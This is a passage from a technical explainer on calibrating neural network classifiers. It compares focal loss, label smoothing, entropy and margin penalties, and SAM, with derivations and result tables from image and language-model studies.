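The newer models were better calibrated on unfamiliar images. When photographs are blurred, noisy or from a different collection, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. This makes an overconfident model's calibration worse but brings an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts, while others became roughly calibrated or slightly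 overconfident.

A temperature fitted on familiar images can undo this advantage. EVA was underconfident on clean ImageNet, so its fitted temperature was below 1. On the two most severe levels of image corruption, the same temperature raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points above the uncorrected value.

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images, using datasets that ranged from 780 breast ultrasounds to about 109,000 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks. Corrupting the skin images raised ECE along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. An architecture whose calibration had improved on shifted ImageNet data no longer showed that improvement after fine-tuning on a small medical dataset, which suggests that the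 improvement came from the training rather than the design.

It is unknown which part of the training causes the underconfidence. The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation, and Hekler and colleagues did not train versions that would separate these factors. Label smoothing plausibly contributes, given Minderer's result for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

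### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser can change calibration even when the architecture, data and loss stay the same. For each update, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss, but it requires a second gradient computation per update.

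Tan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why SAM should restrain confidence. Let p be the probability of the true class at the original weights and p̃ the probability after the uphill step. If the loss doesn't curve downwards too sharply along the step, then for a single example

p̃ ≤ exp(−ρg/2) · p

where g is the length of the gradient. They then show that

−log p̃ ≥ −log p − λH(p) + H(p̃), with λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p)

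Here H is the entropy of a two-way choice, which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Since λ is greater than 1, H(p) has more weight than H(p̃), so minimising the left side should favour a higher entropy at the original weights. But the inequality is loose. If the step lowers the probability from 99% to 90%, the right side is about −0.22, which adds no constraint because a cross-entropy loss is never negative. The argument makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish its size.

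The experiments are more convincing. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found:

| Network | Optimiser | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Stochastic gradient descent | 77.0% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.4% | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

SAM almost closed the calibration gap between the transformer and the ResNet. Temperature scaling would have given most of the same calibration benefit, since SAM's advantage after scaling shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.3 for the ResNet and from 8.0 to 2.0 for the transformer. But SAM also raised the transformer's accuracy by four points, which temperature scaling could not have done.

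Morosini and colleagues found a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Their 20-layer CIFAR-10 network had a test ECE of 2.0 points when trained with SAM, against 6 to 8 with the other optimisers. SAM also gave the highest accuracy, 85.0%.

Training ECE would have given a different ranking. In the group's experiments with a two-layer network, training ECE changed in much the same way under SAM as under ordinary gradient descent. Under Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero, but the network stayed overconfident on test images.

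Sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights, doesn't predict test calibration reliably either. During training, its correlation with test ECE was 0.97 for stochastic gradient descent, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if each possible answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D. Its confidence is then the probability it gives to the token it chooses. Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning usually makes repeated passes over a small labelled dataset, much as training an image classifier did in 2017. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes overfitting and overconfident wrong answers as frequent results of fine-tuning.

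Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model was right 85.3% of the time and had an ECE of 14.4 points. In one run, its average confidence was 99.7% when it was right and 98.5% when it was wrong. The median margin was 22, or odds of about four billion to one in favour of the correct answer over its closest rival. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 3.5 points.

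Fine-tuning doesn't always produce this result. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions each. The models had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and began with ECEs of 29.9, 21.0 and 16.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy reduced these to 7.4, 8.8 and 6.0. The improvement also held on a second question set not used in training.

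Both groups used cross-entropy, so the loss alone can't explain why Akturk's models were so much more overconfident. Akturk's models may have trained for longer after fitting their training examples, but the groups also used different models and amounts of data.

Reinforcement learning left the Qwen3 models overconfident. It rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever probability the model gave it. ECE after this training was 24.4, 17.0 and 14.8 points, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the small improvement in ECE to higher accuracy. Unlike the conventionally fine-tuned models, the models trained this way also wrote out their reasoning before answering.

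That reasoning largely determines the confidence before the model gives its answer. Before any fine-tuning, at least 94% of sampled answers had a probability above 99%, whether or not they were correct. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 100%. The probability of the answer token therefore reflects how clearly the preceding text points to an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

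The evidence on instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their untuned versions on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight such pairs on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Calibration worsened in five pairs and improved in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, where ECE fell from 17.3 points to 6.6. The models answered in free text, and the confidence came from the probability of the whole answer, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those on MMLU.

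### What predicts overconfidence better than size

Akturk and colleagues fine-tuned a large and a small model from each of two families. On ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, the error rate predicts ECE almost exactly:

| Model | ARC-C error | ARC-C ECE | RACE error | RACE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 13.4% | 13.1 | 8.1% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28.5% | 27.7 | 15.7% | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 19.6 | 10.3% | 7.4 |
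| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.4 | 24.2% | 14.0 |

The smaller model in each family is more overconfident because it makes more mistakes at nearly the same confidence. This is the reverse of Guo's result. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, ECE is only 58% to 71% of the error rate. RACE is far larger than ARC-C, which may have made it harder for the models to memorise.

A simpler model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared a fine-tuned text encoder (a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it) with a classifier that only counts short sequences in the text. With all the training data, the simple classifier had an ECE of 15.9 points, well above the encoder's. Even with fitted temperatures, the encoder was overconfident by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and 6.6 with all of it. More data from the same source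 didn't steadily improve its calibration, and the differences between dataset sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs.

The gap between training and test accuracy is a better guide to overconfidence than the number of parameters, because cross-entropy pulls confidence towards the training accuracy. Less of that gap turns into overconfidence if something in the training, such as SAM or label smoothing, held confidence down. Confidence can be checked without labelled test data, and if a classifier of any size is more than 99% confident on nearly every new input, its ECE will be close to its error rate.

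## How does focal loss lower confidence?

Focal loss lowers confidence by giving little weight to training examples that the network already classifies correctly with high probability. It is cross-entropy multiplied by one extra factor:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by the factor (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class and γ (gamma) is a number, zero or higher, that the practitioner chooses. With γ = 0, the factor is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example with p = 90% keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while one with p = 20% keeps 64%.

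Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where most of the image regions a program examines contain only background. Together, these easy regions can contribute more to the loss than the few that contain objects, and the extra factor reduces their share. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed focal loss for calibration in 2020. They reasoned that confident, correct training examples keep driving the logits up long after the network has learned to classify them, so those examples should count for less.

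### How the gradient changes

For a single example, the gradient of focal loss with respect to the last-layer weights is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

The first term is the factor in the loss itself. The second arises because raising p also shrinks that factor, which lowers the loss further. Some values of g are:

| Probability of the true class | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
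|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |

For every γ, g is close to 1 when p is near zero, rises a little, and then falls to zero at p = 100%. As it falls, it crosses 1 at about 37% for γ = 1, 25% for γ = 3 and 20% for γ = 5. Focal loss therefore pushes the probability of the true class up harder than cross-entropy does when p is below the crossing point, and less hard when p is above it. This fits Mukhoti and colleagues' observation that the focal networks had larger last-layer weights than the cross-entropy network at the start of training and smaller ones by the end.

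Focal loss slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it. In the three-class example with logits s, 0 and 0, cross-entropy training eventually needs about 2.7 times as many steps for each further unit of s as for the one before. With focal loss the ratio is e^(γ+1), or about 55 for γ = 3. After long training, s is therefore roughly 1/(γ+1) as large as under cross-entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and three with focal loss, using γ = 1, 2 and 3. Late in training, the cross-entropy network's test NLL rose, while the focal networks' stayed low. The focal networks were less confident in their correct predictions throughout training, and their NLL on misclassified images rose much less. Calibration improved with each increase in γ.

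Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same effect in a logistic regression with only two weights, trained on 4,000 points after flipping a tenth of the labels. Both losses gave the same dividing line, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights, and nearly all of that model's errors had a confidence above 90%. The model trained with focal loss made the same errors with far lower confidence. That isn't clearly an improvement, because with a tenth of the labels flipped, 90% is the right confidence for points far from the line, including those the model gets wrong.

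### Choosing γ for each example

A higher γ restrains confidence more, but only up to a point. At γ = 7, g has already fallen to 0.05 when the true class has a probability of 50%, so learning can stall while the network is still uncertain.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore recommend setting γ separately for each example. They wanted g to be above 1 when the probability of the true class is below about 25%, and below 1 otherwise. Solving g(p, γ) = 1 for γ led them to use γ = 5 when that probability is below 20% and γ = 3 otherwise. The probability comes from the network's current prediction, so an example's γ can change during training.

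The rule differs little from a constant γ of 3. Compared with that constant, it strengthens the gradient by at most a tenth, and only when the probability is below about 13%. Between 13% and 20%, it weakens the gradient. The two versions had broadly similar calibration errors in the paper's experiments.

### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues offer a second explanation, which links focal loss to the entropy H of the predicted probabilities. For γ of at least 1,

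focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γ · H

The proof replaces (1 − p)^γ with 1 − γp, which is never larger, and shows that the remaining term is at most γ times the entropy. Minimizing the resulting lower bound would favor predictions that fit the labels but stay spread out over the classes.

However, the bound barely constrains confident predictions, where overconfidence does most harm. With γ = 3 and p = 90%, focal loss is about 0.0001, while the right-hand side is at most −0.87. Focal loss is never negative, so the inequality adds nothing here. The gradient factor explains the effect more reliably because it is exact at every confidence level.

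### Why the lowest focal loss isn't at the true probability

Focal loss is not a proper loss. Suppose that cases with the same features are positive 80% of the time, and the model predicts p for all of them. With γ = 2, the expected focal loss is

−0.8 · (1 − p)² · log p − 0.2 · p² · log(1 − p)

Under cross-entropy, the positive cases push the logit up with a total force of 0.8·(1 − p), and the negative cases push it down with a force of 0.2·p. At p = 80%, both forces are 0.16, so the prediction stays there. Focal loss multiplies the upward force by g(p, 2) and the downward force by g(1 − p, 2). At 80% these factors are 0.11 and 1.16, which makes the downward force about ten times as strong as the upward one. The prediction falls until

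0.8 · (1 − p) · g(p, 2) = 0.2 · p · g(1 − p, 2)

The solution is p ≈ 62.7%, where both sides are about 0.107. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) use the same example in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* and report about 62%. Raising γ moves the minimum closer to 50%, and a suitable γ can place it anywhere between 50% and 80%.

In this example, a model that minimizes focal loss would be underconfident by 17 points even with unlimited data. The distortion disappears only when the outcome is certain or the classes are equally likely.

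### A proper loss with a hidden layer

The distortion follows a fixed formula, so it can be reversed. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, show that if p₁, p₂ and so on are the predictions that minimise the expected focal loss, the true probability of class k is

h(pₖ) / Σⱼ h(pⱼ), where h(p) = p / g(p, γ)

For two classes and γ = 2, this map turns 62.7% back into 80%.

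Komisarenko and Kull use the map to split focal loss into two steps. The first applies the map to the network's output, which usually raises its confidence, and the second scores the result with a proper loss. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding the map as a fixed final layer, training the whole network with a proper loss, and removing the layer before use. The gradients are identical in both cases.

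The hidden layer acts much like temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull prove that it multiplies the logit by a factor between γ + 1 − log(γ+1)/2 and γ + 1. In the 80% example, the bounds are 2.45 and 3, and the actual factor is 2.7. The best single approximation is

1/T ≈ 0.95·γ + 0.85

which differs from the map by less than 0.1 percentage points at every confidence level. With more classes the match is looser and the effect weaker. The multiplier of γ falls from 0.95 to 0.64 for three classes and 0.47 for four, and for large γ the approximation can be off by up to 8 points.

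### How two errors can cancel

The hidden layer explains how an improper loss can improve calibration on test data. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to correct their overconfidence on test data. The layer resembles a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 for commonly used values of γ. Komisarenko and Kull point out that if training on a finite dataset inflates the logits by the same factor under both losses, the two temperatures multiply to about 1. In that case, the underconfidence that focal loss causes on the training data offsets the overconfidence on the test data.

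How much focal loss lowers confidence depends on γ. In the three-class example, logits of 4, 0 and 0 gave a confidence of 96.5% at a test accuracy of 80%, and a temperature of 1.92 would have corrected the difference. By the three-class approximation, γ ≈ 1.6 would shrink the logits by about the same factor, lowering confidence to about 80%. With γ = 3, confidence would drop to 67%, so the network would be underconfident by 13 points instead of overconfident by 16.5.

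A network that memorises its training examples can reach a probability of 100% for every training label, and focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest there. At that point the hidden layer changes nothing. In practice, training stops earlier, and the logits grow more slowly under focal loss, which has a similar effect to the hidden layer. They end up roughly 1/(γ+1) as large as under cross-entropy, almost the same factor as the hidden layer would give for two classes.

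### Does the minimiser still choose the right class?

Focal loss distorts probabilities, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the prediction with the lowest expected focal loss always ranks the classes in order of their true probabilities. Choosing its top class therefore gives the highest possible accuracy. This property is called classification calibration, although it is unrelated to calibrated confidence.

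The prediction with the lowest expected focal loss never ranks a less likely class above a more likely one. If class A is more likely than class B but a prediction gives B the higher probability, swapping the two probabilities lowers the expected loss. This is because the loss falls as the probability given to the true class rises, and A is the true class more often.

The same paper shows which way focal loss distorts confidence. If the top predicted probability is above 50%, the prediction that minimises the loss is always underconfident, unless the outcome is certain. With many classes and a low top probability, it can be slightly overconfident. For example, with 1,000 classes and γ = 1, a prediction of 10% for one class and an even split among the rest corresponds to a true probability of only 9% for that class. This contradicts Komisarenko and Kull's statement that the map from predicted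 to true probabilities never lowers the top probability.

These results describe the best possible predictor with unlimited data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues came close to those conditions by drawing examples from a three-class distribution whose true probabilities they knew. Small networks trained with focal loss had about the same error rate as those trained with cross-entropy, but they were underconfident. Applying the map brought their predictions almost exactly to the true probabilities, while temperature scaling left a clear gap.

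On real images, the map improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet on SVHN but worsened it on CIFAR-10, which has fewer images. Overfitting had already offset much of the underconfidence there, so the map raised confidence too far. The accuracy guarantee has the same limit. It rules out a systematic preference for the wrong class, but doesn't determine which loss will give a particular network fewer errors on new data.

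### When focal loss overshoots

Focal loss makes a network underconfident when γ is too high for the amount of overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best γ on CIFAR-10 was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the data, the best γ was 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting, and therefore more overconfidence for focal loss to offset. On 30 further datasets, cross-entropy gave better results than focal loss in most cases.

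The temperature that a network needs after training shows how far γ has moved it, with values below 1 meaning underconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets and chose the temperatures that minimised ECE on validation data:

| γ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
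| 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With γ = 3, the network is clearly underconfident on CIFAR-10, but its confidence is almost right on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The effect of γ is strongest on the dataset with the fewest classes, as the approximations for two, three and four classes would suggest, although the datasets also differ in difficulty.

Overshoot can therefore be severe with two classes. On a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Mukhoti and colleagues found that γ = 3 raised ECE from 7.4 points to 16.1. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 1.8, and the focal one needed 0.5. Under the two-class approximation, γ = 3 divides the temperature by 3.7, which gives a predicted temperature of 1.8/3.7, or 0.49, for the focal network.

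Focal loss rarely overcorrected the image networks from the same experiments. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) measured them again in *Calibration of Neural Networks* and found that ECE fell with every increase in γ from 0 to 3 for eight of nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception was a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where ECE fell to 1.6 points at γ = 2 and then rose to 2.0 at γ = 3. That network was the most accurate and had the smallest calibration error under cross-entropy, so it had the least overconfidence to correct.

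Combining focal loss with another method that lowers confidence makes underconfidence more likely. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues used it with label smoothing, ECE rose sharply as γ increased. Focal loss is also a poor choice for a network that is already underconfident when trained with cross-entropy. Hekler and colleagues found this underconfidence in the newer image models they tested, each trained with its own procedure.

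### Variants that limit underconfidence

Focal loss considers only the probability of the true class. If that probability is 50%, the loss is the same whether one rival class has 49% or a hundred classes share the rest. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) designed dual focal loss to distinguish these cases:

dual focal loss = −(1 − p + r)^γ · log p

where r is the highest probability among the classes ranked below the true one. With γ = 3 and p = 50%, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.97 if the strongest rival has 49%, but only 0.13 if it has 1%. Ordinary focal loss would use 0.125 in both cases. Dual focal loss therefore keeps pushing the true class up while a close rival remains, which reduces the range of predictions where the minimiser is underconfident.

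Tao and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the rival's probability, r. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, focal loss with the per-example rule gave an ECE of 1.6 points and dual focal loss gave 0.5. Replacing r with a constant 0.1 gave 1.2, so part of the improvement came from a larger factor. A constant of 0.2 gave 2.1, which was worse than focal loss without a constant. Using the average of all the lower-ranked probabilities worked about as well as using the strongest rival, so the choice of rival seems to matter little.

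Another weakness of focal loss is that the same γ can be too low for some predictions and too high for others. In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) sorted the validation predictions of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 into 15 bins of equal size. Overall, γ = 4 gave the best ECE. In the least confident bin, γ = 3 left the network overconfident. In the middle bin, γ = 3 was about right and γ = 4 made the network underconfident. The per-example rule wasn't best in every bin either.

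AdaFocal gives each bin its own γ and updates it during training:

new γ = old γ · exp(λ · (C − A))

C and A are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin on validation data, and λ sets how fast γ changes. If λ is 1 and the bin is overconfident by 5 points, γ rises by about 5%. It keeps rising until the overconfidence disappears, and falls if the bin becomes underconfident. The new γ then applies to training examples whose true-class probability is in the same range. Ghosh and colleagues found that lowering confidence on those examples also lowered it on validation examples in that range, though they expect this link to hold only loosely.

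An earlier version of the method set γ to exp(λ·(C − A)), so γ returned to 1 as soon as a bin was calibrated, even if a higher value had calibrated it. Computing each new γ from the previous one solves that problem.

Reducing γ to zero only turns focal loss into cross-entropy, and a model trained with cross-entropy may still be underconfident, as Ghosh and colleagues saw with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When γ falls below a threshold, AdaFocal therefore switches to inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ · log p, which gives extra weight to confident examples and pushes their probabilities higher.

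Tao and colleagues compared the variants under the same training settings and also combined them. The ECEs, in points and without temperature scaling, were:

| Network and dataset | Focal loss, per-example rule | AdaFocal | Dual focal loss | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
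| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Both variants clearly improve on the per-example rule, but most differences between them are too small to rank them, especially since the experiments used a single random seed. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's published ECE, even after corresponding with its developers, and suspect a small difference in settings such as weight decay. Their AdaFocal networks were still overconfident on CIFAR-100, where they needed a temperature of 1.52. AdaFocal also needs labelled validation data throughout training, and the same data could be used to fit a temperature afterwards.

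### Does flatter loss explain the improvement?

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, propose that focal loss improves calibration by reducing the curvature of the loss. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that the largest curvature of the validation loss fell steadily as γ rose. But ECE was lowest at γ of about 3 or 4 for most architectures and about 10 for a vision transformer, and it rose again as curvature fell further.

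They also added a direct penalty on curvature to cross-entropy when training a two-layer network on CIFAR-10. Stronger penalties gave lower ECE, which shows that focal loss isn't the only way to lower it. But the penalty could work by keeping the logits small, with lower curvature as a side effect. Focal loss also reduces curvature almost automatically, because multiplying the loss of confident examples by a small factor flattens that loss.

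Kimura and Naganuma present the link between curvature and calibration as a conjecture. Evidence from other training methods is mixed. Morosini and colleagues found that sharpness tracked test ECE closely under stochastic gradient descent but hardly at all under AdamW or Muon. The size of the logits explains more of the results than curvature does, including why too high a γ makes a network underconfident.

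## How do label smoothing, entropy penalties and margin penalties work?

Focal loss slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it, because the loss is still lowest when every training label has a probability of 100%. Label smoothing, entropy penalties and margin penalties change where the loss is lowest, so that the best logits for a training example are finite. None of them measures calibration, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, group them with methods that have no direct connection to calibration error. All three reduce confidence by an amount that the practitioner chooses, which may not suit the network.

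### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, which no finite logits can match. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, proposed taking a share α of that probability and spreading it evenly over all K classes. The targets become

1 − α + α/K for the true class, and α/K for each other class.

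Training then minimises cross-entropy against these targets. On average, this has the same effect as replacing each label with a random class with probability α.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The gradient of cross-entropy for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so the logits stop moving once the two agree. That happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. In general, the best gap is

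ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the same α, it is about 9.1, although the target confidence is still 90%.

The three-class example with logits s, 0 and 0 gives an idea of how much smoothing a network needs. When every training prediction is right, the smoothed loss is

log(eˢ + 2) − (1 − 2α/3)·s

This is the earlier formula for the average loss, with 1 − 2α/3 in place of the accuracy. Training now pulls confidence towards 1 − 2α/3 instead of 100%. At α = 0.3 that is 80%, which matches the test accuracy in the example. At α = 0.1 it is 93.3%, so the network would still be overconfident by 13 points. The right α depends on the test error, which can't be measured on the training set.

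Smoothing also distorts the predicted probabilities when overfitting isn't a problem. With unlimited data, the prediction that minimizes the smoothed loss for a class with true probability q is (1 − α)q + α/K. In a two-class problem with α = 0.1, a true probability of 80% becomes 77%. Focal loss with γ = 2 lowers it much further, to 62.7%. Smoothing never changes the order of the classes.

Szegedy's group used label smoothing to improve accuracy, and ImageNet error fell by about 0.2 points. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) later measured its effect on calibration. With α = 0.05, smoothing cut ECE from 15.0 points to 2.4 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. With α = 0.1, it cut ECE from 7.1 to 3.5 for an ImageNet network and from 5.6 to 1.9 for an English-to-German translation model.

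Later results have been less favourable where cross-entropy left less overconfidence to remove. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, varied α for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet:

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 3.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.1 | 18.0 |

Beyond 0.1, each further 0.1 of smoothing adds nearly 6 points, which is roughly what the formula for the best prediction implies. An α of 0.1 lowers every high probability by about a tenth of its value, or 6.5 points for a confidence of 65%, which was about the network's accuracy. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-100, where smoothing raised a ResNet-50's ECE from about 6 points to 11.

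More recent work studies language models, which often become overconfident during fine-tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and considered label smoothing as a remedy. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), smoothing helps models stay calibrated through fine-tuning, except those with large vocabularies and small internal layers, which cannot easily become overconfident.

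### The confidence penalty

Instead of changing the labels, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the entropy H of the predicted probabilities from the loss:

−log p − β·H

Here p is the probability of the true class. A confident prediction has low entropy and so receives little of this reduction.

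The penalty, too, sets a finite best gap. Suppose the true class leads every other class by the same gap s. As s grows, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − p, while the penalty term rises at a rate of β·s·p·(1 − p). The two balance when

s·p = 1/β

With ten classes, an entropy penalty of weight β = 0.1 barely limits confidence, because it balances the cross-entropy loss only when the correct class's logit is about 10 above the others, where confidence is 99.96%. Raising β to about 0.24 lowers confidence to 91%, the same as label smoothing with α = 0.1, and β = 1 lowers it to 48%.

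Pereyra and colleagues chose β for accuracy, and their best values were 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST network got only 1.2% of its test images wrong, so a confidence near 48% would have made it severely underconfident. A setting that is good for accuracy can evidently be far from the best for calibration. When Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, ECE hardly changed on some tasks, such as 20 Newsgroups, a text classification dataset, where it went from 22.8 to 23.0 points.

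Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Up to constants, each adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities p and the uniform distribution u, but in opposite directions:

- Label smoothing adds KL(u‖p), which averages −log pₖ over all classes equally. It goes to infinity if the probability of any class goes to zero.
- The confidence penalty adds KL(p‖u), which weights each class by its predicted probability and never exceeds log K.

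Smoothing therefore keeps pushing up the probability of every wrong class, however implausible, while the confidence penalty has almost no effect on classes to which the network already gives almost no probability. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, place label smoothing in a wider family of entropy penalties. They prove that label smoothing doesn't allow sparse predictions, in which some outcomes have a probability of exactly zero, and recommend other penalties from the family for language generation. In their experiments, the entropy of the trained model explained most of the differences in performance, whichever penalty was used.

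Pereyra and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only when entropy fell below a threshold. This seemed to speed up training, but it added a second setting to tune, and they mostly got similar results without it.

### Penalising only large logit gaps

Margin-based label smoothing applies a similar threshold to the logits. Its starting point is that ordinary smoothing is already a penalty on logit gaps. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that smoothing adds exactly

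α · (logit of the true class − average logit)

to cross-entropy. When the prediction is right, the true class has the top logit, so this term is α times the average distance from the top logit to all the logits. The slope is constant. An example with a gap of 1 gets the same downward push as one with a gap of 10, although the network is already unsure about the first.

Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing, focal loss and the confidence penalty are all approximate versions of this linear penalty, which by itself would make all the logits equal. For smoothing the argument is sound. If D is the average distance from the top logit, then

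D − log K ≤ KL(u‖p) ≤ D

so the divergence and the linear penalty never differ by more than log K. The case for the other two is weaker. The confidence penalty's divergence can't exceed log K, however large the gaps become, while a linear penalty grows without limit. Focal loss belongs to the group only through its entropy bound, which barely constrains confident predictions.

Their alternative leaves gaps below a threshold m alone:

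cross-entropy + λ · Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

where z_max is the top logit. They fixed λ at 0.1 and used m = 6 for CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups and m = 10 for Tiny ImageNet. For a correctly classified training example with equal wrong logits, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy as soon as the gap passes m, so the gap stops there. With ten classes and m = 6, that means a confidence of 97.8%. Ordinary smoothing with α = 0.05, the value they compared against, stops at a gap of 5.3 and a confidence of 95.5%. The two caps are similar, and the main difference is that the margin version exerts no pull below the cap.

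The ECEs, in points, were:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| CUB (200 bird species), ResNet-101 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 22.8 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |

Tuning explains part of the advantage. Liu and colleagues mostly chose m on validation data for each task, but took α from earlier papers and kept β fixed. With an untuned m of 20, ECE was about 3 points on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, close to that of ordinary smoothing. On the bird images, though, they reused the m from Tiny ImageNet and still nearly halved the ECE of label smoothing. In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-100, the margin version had an ECE of 4.8 points, far below ordinary smoothing's 11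 but only about a point below cross-entropy's.

### Fixing the length of the logit vector

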